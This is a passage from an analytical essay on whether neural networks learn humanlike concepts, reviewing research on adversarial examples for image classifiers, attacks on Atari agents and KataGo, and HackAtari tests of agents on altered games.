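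Buckner doesn't think we should dismiss a feature just because people can't perceive it. Some birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts are real and may matter a great deal to the birds.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is *grue* if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both generalisations equally, yet we expect emeralds to be green after that date too. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of which similarities matter, because ancestors with a useful sense of similarity tended to survive. A classifier did not evolve this way, so there is little reason to expect it to prefer the same generalisations as we do. Buckner argues that this alone doesn't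 make its generalisations wrong.

To identify artefacts, he suggests checking whether very different learning methods arrive at the same feature, and whether changing the feature has the expected effects. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) comes close to the first check. It tested whether non-robust features taken from ordinary classifiers were also useful to networks that learn in other ways, for example from pictures without labels. Unlike robust features, they were of little use to those networks. This makes them look more like shortcuts peculiar to one way of training than like the bird's extra colours, although they do help a classifier to label new photographs.

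### Adversarial pictures and people

People sometimes respond to adversarial changes too, so we can't simply say that classifiers use information that human vision ignores. Firestone's example of the doglike cat comes from *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues. They designed changes to fool a group of networks at once, then showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second. The changes made people more likely to choose the wrong one of two labels. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. This reduced accuracy much less, so the slight loss of picture quality alone doesn't explain the effect.

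Firestone's example of people and classifiers agreeing about meaningless patterns comes from his study with Zhenglong Zhou, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They asked people to guess which label a machine had given each picture, and people did well above chance for most of the pictures. The two researchers explain this as Buckner does with his duck example, by saying that networks can't separate what a picture looks like from what it shows.

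Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers re-examined this work in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that people and networks agreed much less than it had seemed, and that agreement varied greatly from picture to picture. It also depended on which other labels people could choose from. If a network labels a pattern of black and yellow stripes "school bus", people will probably pick the same label when the alternative is "violin", but they may not when it is "wasp". Agreement in the first case might require only that people and the network both respond to colour.

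A later experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The picture didn't have to contain a cat. People chose the version that the researchers had altered towards "cat" slightly but reliably more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

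So human vision is somewhat sensitive to these patterns, but far less than networks are. The kind of change that slightly biases a person's forced choice between two nearly identical pictures can reverse a network's answer. No one in the last experiment mistook a vase for a cat. These studies are good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivities, but rather weak evidence that they classify pictures in the same way.

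### How robust the best classifiers have become

Adversarial training has improved a lot since 2014, but classifiers are still much less accurate under attack. The usual benchmark is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers against a fixed set of strong attacks. In its best-known test, on CIFAR-10, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. *Auto-ART* (2026) used a set of strong leaderboard entries from March 2026, including a network that correctly classified 88.7% of unaltered pictures and 66.1% under attack.

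The best results are somewhat higher. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached about 74%, and estimated from the trend that accuracy would level off near 90% with larger networks and more data. The study also showed people a small sample of the pictures that had fooled its best network. It estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of these tiny pictures no longer clearly showed the original object after the attacks.

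On that estimate, the best classifier was about 16 points behind people, rather than the 26 points one gets by assuming that people are perfect. The comparison still favours people in one way, because they saw only pictures designed to fool a network. The attacker could calculate how each pixel affected the network and choose the most damaging change, but nobody can do that for a human brain.

CIFAR-10 is also an easy case. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, networks ranked in the twenties on RobustBench classify only about 31% of pictures correctly under attack, and even without any alteration only about 65%.

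Robust classifiers are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust classifiers on each of its tests scored 4.6 to 15.1 points below the median ordinary classifier on such pictures. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gap between robust classifiers and the best ordinary one was still more than 13 points in the latest year. This is roughly what Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts, since adversarial training stops a network from using features that are informative but fragile. People seem to recognise objects very well without those features, so these networks must still have something to learn about robust recognition.

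### What fragility proves

The experiments with shifted labels are strong evidence that an ordinary classifier's answer depends partly on features that people use very little or not at all. Such a classifier therefore fails the stability part of the standard for a humanlike concept. It is hard to blame the test for this failure, because people barely notice the change and the network has the same labels to choose from as before.

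Adversarial examples don't establish the stronger claim that the classifier has no concept of a cat. That would require assuming that anything with a concept relies only on features that can't mislead it, which isn't true of people. A good recording will fool a birdwatcher who identifies a warbler by its song, but the birdwatcher still knows what a warbler is. The comparison is imperfect because the birdwatcher can also look for the bird, while the classifier has no second way to check its answer. This difference is a reason to doubt that the classifier can reuse its concept flexibly, but adversarial examples don't test reuse.

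The unfamiliar features may also overlap with familiar ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could alter the few pixels that matter for the whiskers without a person noticing. If this proposal is right, the network would be responding to cats after all, but giving too much weight to details that are easy to fake.

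Goodfellow and colleagues were therefore right that high accuracy can hide a very different way of classifying pictures from ours. But their metaphor of a façade wrongly suggests that nothing lies behind the accuracy. At least some of these errors come from regularities that hold for new photographs and that other networks also learn. Whether these regularities count as concepts depends on what else a network can do with them. The evidence that they are of little use outside ordinary classification is, if anything, a stronger argument against calling them concepts than the panda misclassified as a gibbon.

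## What adversarial attacks show about game-playing agents

Atari agents use convolutional networks much like those in image classifiers and, as one would expect, are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. But an attack on an agent is harder to interpret. A photograph has a correct label, but nobody tells a DQN which move is correct, and a different move isn't always worse. A bad move also changes every screen that follows, whereas a classifier's mistake doesn't affect the next picture.

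### Attacks on Atari agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents trained on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C (the method behind Marcus's Breakout example) or TRPO. A3C and TRPO both learn directly how likely the agent should be to make each move. All the agents used the network design of the 2015 DQN. The researchers had no list of correct moves, so they assumed that the move a network rated highest was correct.

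The attacks used the gradient-sign method and often needed to change each pixel by no more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the altered screen in one would erase the attack. Changes this small still cut the score by half or more in many cases. Agents trained with any of the three methods were vulnerable, but DQNs were more so, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

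Attacks designed for one agent also lowered the scores of others that had learned the same game. They did less damage to a network trained by the same method from different starting weights than to the original agent, and even less to one trained by a different method, but scores still fell substantially in most games. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that attacks made for DQN remain effective against agents trained with the related methods A2C and PPO.

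The falls in score probably exaggerate how wrong a DQN's values are for any single screen. Suppose the ball in Pong is still far away, and the network gives "up" a value of 0.80 and "down" a value of 0.79. The values are close because both are based on good play from the next move onwards, and a paddle that goes the wrong way for a fifteenth of a second can easily come back. An attacker who shifts the two estimates by just over 0.005 in opposite directions reverses the choice. One reversal does almost no harm, but an attacker who manages it on every screen can keep the paddle away from the ball for the whole game, so a DQN could lose every point even with nearly correct values. This might partly explain why DQNs did worse than the other agents, though Huang and colleagues didn't test it.

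The network's indecision between up and down only partly excuses it. An equally undecided person would not be swayed by a change they couldn't see, so the DQN still fails the stability part of the standard for a humanlike concept. We learn little from the attack about whether the network keeps track of the ball at all.

Huang and colleagues also tested attacks that could change only a few pixels, but by a large amount. In their example from Pong, the most damaging change of this kind drew a fake ball below the real one, and the network chose a move that missed the real ball. This is a small hint that the network's choice depends on something like the position of a ball, since it is hard to see why a ball-shaped patch would be so effective otherwise. In most of their tests, attacks of this kind also worked nearly as well on agents trained by a different method. But a person who saw two balls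 would know that something was wrong, because Pong has only one.

### Patterns that disrupt several games

Korkmaz (2021) argues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* that game-playing agents, like the classifiers Ilyas and colleagues studied, learn non-robust features, and that agents for different games share some of them.

The experiment used agents trained with Double DQN. A damaging pattern was found for one randomly chosen screen, then added to every screen of another game session, either in the same Atari game or in a different one. One search method produced sparse patterns, and the other spread the change over more of the screen. Damage is given as a percentage, where 0% is the agent's normal score and 100% is the score from making the worst possible move every time. Random noise of the same overall size did at most 8% damage.

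| Game under attack | Same game, sparse | Same game, spread out | Other game, sparse | Other game, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 76% | 12% | 50% | 2% |
| Road Runner | 96% | 65% | 82% | 92% |
| James Bond | 61% | 2% | 91% | 30% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 96% | 99% | 4% |
| Time Pilot | 52% | 23% | 31% | 2% |
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |

The sparse patterns transferred very well to other games, but the spread-out ones had almost no effect in three of the six. The claim that agents share vulnerabilities across games therefore depends a good deal on the search method.

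Korkmaz also recorded which actions the patterns caused the agent to choose. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the changed choices went to a single action, and the agent got stuck where almost any other action would have freed it. In James Bond, the most common replacement was an action that kept the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. She argues that a pattern that pushes the agent towards the same action on many different screens probably corresponds to a feature the network uses to choose that action.

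That seems reasonable within one game. It is less convincing across games, because it is unclear what useful information a pattern could carry in both Road Runner and Pong. The agents have similar networks and training, and they shrink the screen in the same way. Any of these could give them a common weakness. Her results held for other variants of DQN, but those are closely related methods. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same finding as evidence of an approximately linear structure in the networks. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of how small changes add up, and it doesn't require shared features.

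Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on such patterns to see whether they were useful. Korkmaz did not, so her experiments show that agents are sensitive to patterns people ignore, but not whether those patterns help in playing the game.

### How much of the score robust training saves

Adding altered pictures to the training set made classifiers more robust, but the same method works poorly for DQNs. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a DQN on Pong while attacking half of the frames. Without attacks, the agent won by only about 10 points instead of the usual 21, and under attack it still lost every point.

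Their own method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. Let *a\** be the action with the highest value on the real screen. Among all the altered screens that the attacker is allowed to produce, training looks for the screen *ŝ* and the rival action *a* that make the following difference as large as possible:

Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)

If the result is positive, some permitted change would make the agent switch to another action, and the penalty grows with that action's lead. Once *a\** leads by a small fixed margin even on the worst altered screen, a larger lead no longer reduces the penalty. One version of the method calculates an upper limit on this difference, which can be used to prove that no permitted change would alter a particular move. For changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, Zhang and colleagues proved this for every move in Pong and Freeway and for 98% in Bank Heist, but for only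 47.5% in Road Runner.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) compares several successors to SA-DQN. Its own method, CAR-DQN, trains the network to reduce its largest errors on altered screens instead of its average error. The scores below are averages over 50 games, and all the robust training used screen changes of at most 1/255.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, 1/255 | CAR-DQN, no attack | CAR-DQN, 1/255 | CAR-DQN, 5/255 |
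|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 27.6 |
| Bank Heist | 1317 | 22 | 1350 | 1348 | 1191 |
| Road Runner | 41,492 | 0 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 15,592 |

So a DQN can keep its full score under attacks that would reduce an ordinary DQN's score to zero, without playing worse when it isn't under attack. Larger changes still lower scores a lot in Road Runner, where the best robust agent, trained by a different method called RADIAL, kept about half its score at 5/255. Even a change of that size is smaller than the 8/255 usually used to test classifiers on CIFAR-10.

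Some of the reported progress may also depend on weak tests. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) found that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of agents that average their choices over noisy copies of the screen. Its improved version of these agents earned 2.7 times the reward of the best other robust agents under the strongest attack. Proving how far a score can fall is harder than proving that one move stays the same, and research on this continues, including *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

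These studies measure scores, and a robust score doesn't imply humanlike features. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example, an artificial game with three states. The best ordinary strategy earns 100 in total, but an attacker who can disguise one state as another reduces that to 0. A player who ignores the state and moves at random earns 50 with or without the attacker, so this player is perfectly robust without having a concept of anything in the game. A robust DQN does better than random play, but its training defines a small change by how much each pixel changes, not by what matters in the game. By that measure, moving the ball slightly in Pong is a large change because a few pixels change a lot, and brightening the whole screen a little is a small one, even though only the ball's movement matters to play.

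### Brightness, blur and one-pixel shifts

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested this kind of harmless change by altering the screen's brightness and contrast, blurring it slightly, rotating it by a few degrees, or shifting it by a pixel or two. None of these changes used the network's weights. Even so, an ordinary Double DQN lost about 98% of its score in Bank Heist when the picture moved one pixel in each direction, and it lost every point in Pong after a shift of at most two pixels. In Time Pilot, the various changes reduced its score by roughly 60%.

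These failures are better evidence about whether agents learn concepts than the invisible attacks are. We can excuse an agent for losing to an opponent who has studied its weights, but an image can shift one pixel to the right by accident. Because the walls and the score display never moved during training, the network could fail on the shifted image and still have learned about objects in their usual places.

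She then compared ordinary agents with agents trained by SA-DQN's method and by RADIAL. Over a range of modest increases in brightness, the robustly trained agents' performance collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary agent's hardly fell. But with blurring in Bank Heist, the ordinary agent lost 98% of its score and the SA-DQN agent only 0.3%, though the RADIAL agent did as badly as the ordinary one. In most of the remaining comparisons at fixed settings, every agent lost nearly all of its score. Robust training clearly doesn't make agents see the screen as a person does, though it doesn't always make them more fragile either.

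Korkmaz suggests that the training protects agents against changes in fine detail, where adversarial patterns mostly lie, but makes them more vulnerable to broad changes, such as shifts in brightness. Her earlier study also found that adversarial patterns computed for ordinary agents still worked on agents trained with SA-DQN's method, doing 40% damage in Road Runner, 76% in Bank Heist and 100% in Pong. These patterns presumably changed some pixels by more than the 1/255 that the training had covered.

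*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses an image generator to change the meaning of a game screen while keeping it realistic, and reports that this defeated all the leading defences. This is a serious security problem, but it is weaker evidence about whether agents learn concepts, because a person shown a convincing picture of the ball in the wrong place would go to the wrong place too.

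### Go programs and the ring-shaped group

Some of the best evidence that an agent can play superbly with a faulty concept comes from Go, and it involves no altered pictures. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is *alive* if the opponent can't capture it, however well they play. Judging which groups are alive is one of the most basic skills in Go.

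KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. Like AlphaZero, it learned from games against itself and searches ahead before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to look for KataGo's weaknesses using only legal moves. The opponent learned to create positions in which a group of KataGo's stones forms a ring around some enemy stones while other enemy stones surround the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. The positions are unusual, but an amateur can see that the group is in danger.

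Letting KataGo search longer didn't solve the problem. The opponent could still win when KataGo's search made ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, also learned to use the strategy without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it, so the weakness can't be specific to one set of weights.

KataGo's developers added positions of this type to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then trained the opponent further, and it won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added these new positions too, another opponent, which used a larger and more oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 visits per move. These rates are lower than against the undefended program, so the extra training probably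 helped. But the new rings differed from the old ones in ways that hardly affect correct play, and Tseng and colleagues describe all of them as easy for a person to handle.

The KataGo attack bears on concepts much more directly than the Atari attacks do. The network receives an ordinary board with every stone correctly marked, so a misleading input can't explain the error. KataGo misjudges whether a group of stones is "alive", a concept Go players use themselves. A longer search doesn't remove the error, so it is hard to attribute it to a lack of computing time.

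One possible explanation is that the network has learned to judge a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. This method could work for any group with ends but count the same support twice when the stones form a loop. The win rates can't confirm this explanation, but they suggest that KataGo relies on something narrower than the definition of a living group and learned each new kind of ring more or less as a separate case.

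### Human blind spots

A defender of the programs can reply that people also have exploitable blind spots, such as those magicians use. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess puzzles missed most of its moves at first, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept of an attack. The contest with KataGo was also unequal, because its opponent could practise against a program whose weights never changed, whereas no one has been able to test a human Go champion for weaknesses over thousands of games that the champion then forgets.

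This is a good reply to the claim that KataGo has no concept of a living group. A program that misjudged ordinary groups could not beat professionals, so whatever KataGo has learned must match the human concept in nearly every position in normal play. The reply is a weaker defence of the claim that the two concepts are the same. The grandmasters missed moves at the limit of what people can find, but KataGo is wrong about something basic, whether a group is alive. A person who loses a large group in this way, and then hears why, will probably be suspicious of the next ring, whatever its shape.

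Like the chess concepts from AlphaZero, this evidence doesn't apply directly to a DQN. Breakout has no opponent who could steer the agent into strange but legal positions, so researchers who want to test the agent's concepts without changing individual pixels have to change the game.

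## What happens when a familiar game is changed

The Breakout tests that Marcus relies on come from Vicarious, a Californian AI company. Its researchers used A3C to train an agent on their own copy of the game until it played expertly, then tested it on altered copies without further training. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes five alterations: a higher paddle, a wall in the middle of the screen, bricks that deduct points when hit, a randomly placed target, and several balls to keep in play at once.

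The A3C agent failed when the paddle was higher or there was an extra wall. Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a post for general readers, concludes that deep reinforcement learning "wins the game but misses the point". On this account, A3C had learned joystick moves suited to one version of the game. Kansky and colleagues assume that people would adapt easily.

The post also gives scores for an A3C agent on altered versions of Space Invaders. A perfect score in the original is 50.

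| Version | Random play | A3C agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −8.7 | 44.2 |
| Shields 3% higher | −9.2 | 34.5 |
| Only one alien | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Only two aliens | 0.6 | 6.1 |

With higher shields, the agent still beat random play by 43.7 points, compared with 52.9 in the original, so it lost about 17% of its advantage. With one alien, it did no better than random play, but Vicarious's own planning system scored only 9.7 in this version, so there was hardly any room to do better than chance. The scores also varied a lot from game to game. I put more weight on the Breakout failures, though the post shows those only as short animations.

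### Changing only the background

Raising the paddle changes how one has to play, but in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) kept the rules of Breakout the same and added visual elements to the background that had no effect on the ball. They also used A3C. The middle column below shows how the trained agent performed in the altered game.

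| What they drew | Trained agent | Same agent, pictures translated back |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 302 | – |
| A rectangle the size of a brick | 3 | 362 |
| A square that jumps between three places | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 0 | 338 |

For the last column, Gamrian and Goldberg trained a separate network to translate each picture of the altered game into a picture of the original, and the agent played from these translations with its own weights unchanged. The translator learned from unpaired screenshots of the two games, and it had to be able to turn its translations back into the pictures they came from. Gamrian and Goldberg chose between versions of the translator by how well the agent scored with them, which makes the results look slightly better than they should.

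This is close to evidence of a hidden ability, since the agent had not lost its skill with the paddle. But the translator removed the irrelevant details, which the agent couldn't do itself. People don't need that help, and an agent that needs it fails the stability part of the standard for a humanlike concept.

The translator also made mistakes, sometimes leaving out bricks, smudging them or losing the ball, but the agent still scored 300 or more. The agent could evidently play with some bricks missing but not with an extra rectangle. This makes sense if familiarity is what matters, because bricks disappear all the time in ordinary play and new objects never appear.

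Gamrian and Goldberg also tried *fine-tuning*, continuing to train the old network on the new game. In the best cases this took as long as training a new network from scratch. With the rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while the old ones had difficulty passing 200 in the same time. This is surprising because the old weights already contained a strategy that could score 300 points. Perhaps when an agent suddenly scores almost nothing, training overwrites the old strategy before the agent can benefit from it.

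They saw the same kind of collapse in Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game. An agent trained on the first level with a related method, A2C, scored 0 on each of the later levels, where the scenery and road width differ.

### The same tests with DQN

None of these agents was a DQN, but Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested one in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, using the alternative modes that come with some Atari games. They report that DQN tends to specialise too narrowly in the mode it trained on and can struggle in very similar ones.

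They also tried two standard ways to discourage a network from fitting accidental details, neither of which DQN's designers had used. *Dropout* switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one, and *ℓ2 regularisation* penalises large weights. Farebrother and colleagues found that regularisation can help DQN learn more general features, and that a network starting from these features needed considerably less play to learn a similar game. At least some of what a DQN learns in one game can therefore be useful in the next if it is trained with regularisation, so the failure of fine-tuning in Breakout isn't a fixed property of deep RL agents.

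Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024), in *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, trained a DQN on their own version of Space Invaders. It averaged 510 points out of 1,000. When they partly randomised the enemies' positions, it averaged 280, about the same as random play. It averaged about 310 with new colours and sizes, and about 300 with new pictures for the objects. But they trained the network for only a million steps, or less than five hours of play at 60 frames per second, and it had hardly learned the original game. These results are therefore weak evidence about what DQN learns in a full run.

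### Positions that no player could reach

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran more careful tests on an improved version of DQN. To establish what should count as generalising, they first divided the states of a game into three kinds.

*On-policy* states are those the agent reaches when it plays its usual way from the normal start. *Off-policy* states are those that some other way of playing would reach, such as the positions from human play used as starting points to test DQN on 49 games. *Unreachable* states are legal positions that nobody can get to from the normal start.

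They ask for two things in each kind of state. Write v̂(s) for the agent's estimate of a state's value, v(s) for the reward it actually goes on to collect, and v\*(s) for the reward that perfect play would collect. For on-policy states, the conditions are

|v̂(s) − v(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v(s) < β

where δ and β are small. In other words, the estimate should be accurate and the play should be nearly perfect. The conditions for off-policy and unreachable states are the same except that they apply to each action.

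Witty and colleagues argue that only the unreachable states test generalisation. With enough exploration, an agent that stores its values in a table could visit every reachable state and record the right value for each. It would then satisfy the conditions in all of those states without generalising.

The researchers used Amidar, a game in which the player moves around a grid of 88 line segments, scores the first time it covers each one, and has to avoid five enemies. They wrote their own copy of the game so they could change one thing at a time before play began. They also trained a new agent on each altered version to find out what score was realistic for that version.

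| Change | Score of an agent trained on the altered game, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| Player starts in a random place | 90% |
| One to four segments already covered | 77% |
| One enemy further along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The original agent did worst when some segments were already covered or when it started in a new place. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single segment. In one example, covering one segment in advance cut its reward to about a tenth, although this put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. The table shows that an agent trained on these versions did nearly as well as usual, so high scores were still possible. But without enemies, even an agent trained on that version managed only 14% of the normal score, so a low score there is poor evidence that the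 original agent failed to generalise.

In the normal game, the agent's errors in estimating its future reward were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. In the off-policy and unreachable states, it always overestimated that reward, and its estimates were worst in the conditions where it played worst, so it would stand still while predicting a high future reward.

Witty and colleagues also found that the screens with covered segments and new starting places produced activity in the network's last layer unlike anything from training. The Amidar agent was separating states that we would treat as nearly the same. The player in the corridor game, who confused apples with keys, had instead merged states that look different to us.

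In another experiment, they froze the convolutional layers of each agent and retrained the rest for 25 million steps on a version of the game in which the enemies moved by a different rule. The agents that had performed best with the altered positions did not consistently perform best after retraining. Stability and reuse therefore seem to be separate properties in a network, as they are in the definition of a humanlike concept.

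Amidar may be an especially bad case. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies move on a fixed schedule, so a nearly memorised route can win a lot of points. That explains why the agent learned something so narrow, but it doesn't make what the agent learned any broader.

### Reading the ball or the opponent in Pong

A drop in score shows that something went wrong, but it rarely shows what the agent was relying on. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception in Pong, where using agents whose decisions people can read revealed a previously unreported problem.

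The computer's paddle in Pong moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The height of this paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, and an agent playing against the computer can return the ball by watching its opponent's paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep RL agents rely on the opponent in this way.

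Suppose heights on the screen run from 0 at the bottom to 100 at the top. One policy moves its paddle towards the ball's height, and the other towards the opponent's. Each policy leaves its paddle still if it is within 5 of its target. The positions below are invented.

| Situation | Ball | Opponent | Own paddle | Policy that reads the ball | Policy that reads the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
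| Training | 60 | 58 | 40 | up | up |
| Training | 30 | 33 | 50 | down | down |
| Training | 72 | 70 | 71 | stay | stay |
| Opponent stands still | 55 | 58 | 40 | up | up |
| Opponent stands still | 20 | 58 | 40 | down | up |

In the first three rows, the two policies do the same thing, so they would get the same score in the ordinary game. When the opponent stands still, they can agree by luck, as in the fourth row. In the last row, the ball is low, but the policy that reads the opponent goes up and misses it.

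Blüml and colleagues tested this in Pong by freezing the opponent whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. Their DQN normally won by about 19 points in games played to 21, but it lost by about 15 with the frozen opponent. If anything, the change should have made the game easier, because the opponent could no longer get into position early.

The DQN could represent the ball and still lose the point. A third policy, which aims for the average of the two heights, agrees with the others in all three training rows. In the last row its target is (20 + 58) / 2 = 39, so it stays at 40 and misses. It uses the ball's position but gives the opponent too much weight. In the attack on Pong that drew a fake ball on the screen, agents also seemed to respond to the ball to some extent.

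The test therefore shows that the agent depends on the opponent, but not how much it also uses information about the ball. An experimenter could find out more by fixing the opponent at many heights and recording where the agent moves its paddle. If the agent uses only the opponent's position, its paddle should go to the opponent's height every time. If it averages the positions of the opponent and the ball, the paddle should end up between them. If the unfamiliar picture has disrupted its play, there should be no clear pattern.

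### Making games easier

The Pong test is part of HackAtari, a larger project that tries to fix a weakness in earlier tests. When a DQN does badly in a harder mode of a game, as may have happened in Farebrother's experiments, we can't tell whether it had learned the wrong thing or simply faced a harder task. Blüml and colleagues therefore look mainly at *simplifications*, which they define as changes that don't lower people's scores. They argue that an agent that had really mastered a game should do at least as well when the game gets easier.

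Atari's source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes the games by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game is running. To stop the opponent in Pong, for example, it checks the ball's horizontal speed and restores the opponent's previous position whenever the ball is coming towards the agent. HackAtari has more than 200 variations, and the agents were tested on 32 of them, from 17 games.

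The agents included DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of a game at once and has a more complex network than the original DQN. Each agent trained on 200 million frames of the ordinary game. The researchers then fixed the weights and ran 30 episodes of every version, with a one-in-four chance at each step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action. These random repeats make a memorised sequence of moves much less useful.

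To compare versions of a game, they measure the change in performance as

change = [(new − random new) − (old − random old)] / |old − random old|

where "old" and "new" are the scores in the ordinary and altered games, and the random scores come from an agent that presses buttons at random in each. For DQN in Pong, random play gets −20.6 in both versions, so the result is (5.6 − 39.6) / 39.6, or −86%. A result of −100% means the agent has become no better than random play.

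For the human comparison, they chose 15 games and, for each, one variation in which most agents did worse but they expected people to do as well or better. They recruited 160 people online and kept 128 after excluding those who didn't finish, stopped playing or had technical problems, though the paper also gives the number as 134. Each person practised the ordinary version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Participants earned £7, plus up to £3 for good scores.

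The table gives average scores before and after the change. The averages leave out the best and worst quarters of games, so that a few unusual games don't distort them.

| Game | Change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Player looks like a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 867 → 71 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix | Player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 10,212 → 3,812 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
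| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling | Only the top two pins | 110 → 192 | 34 → 41 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing | Player is red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Floes stand still in line | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
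| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid | Limits on shooting | 2,407 → 13,223 | 14,030 → 757 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields three pixels to the right | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
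| Star Gunner | No mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

People did better in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the extra police cars chase them constantly, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. By the formula above, DQN lost more than 80% of its performance in 13 games, and IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep RL agents consistently rely on shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons, whatever the algorithm. The agents' scores are certainly bad, but supporting this conclusion requires showing both that the agents got much worse compared with people and that shortcuts were the reason.

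### What the percentages hide

The formula can be misleading when a player starts with a very high or very low score. After the change to Breakout, IMPALA lost about three quarters of its points, but its remaining 76 points were still more than seven times what the people scored, for a human-normalised score of about 258%. In Space Invaders, DQN lost 91% of its performance but still did better than the people.

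The Boxing result is misleading in the other direction. People scored −2.75 in the ordinary game, which is worse than pressing buttons at random, and −0.93 in the altered one. The formula gives an improvement of about 53%, but they only lost by a little less. In Asterix, people's average score rose fifteenfold, but the score for random play also rose more than ninefold. Objects are evidently worth far more points in the altered game, and subtracting the random score doesn't correct for that.

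Although IMPALA lost more than half its performance in most games, its average over all the variations was still better than that of professional testers. This doesn't show that it copes well with change in general, because the average combines very different results. IMPALA scored zero in the altered versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest, but remained far above any human score in the study in those of Space Invaders and Star Gunner.

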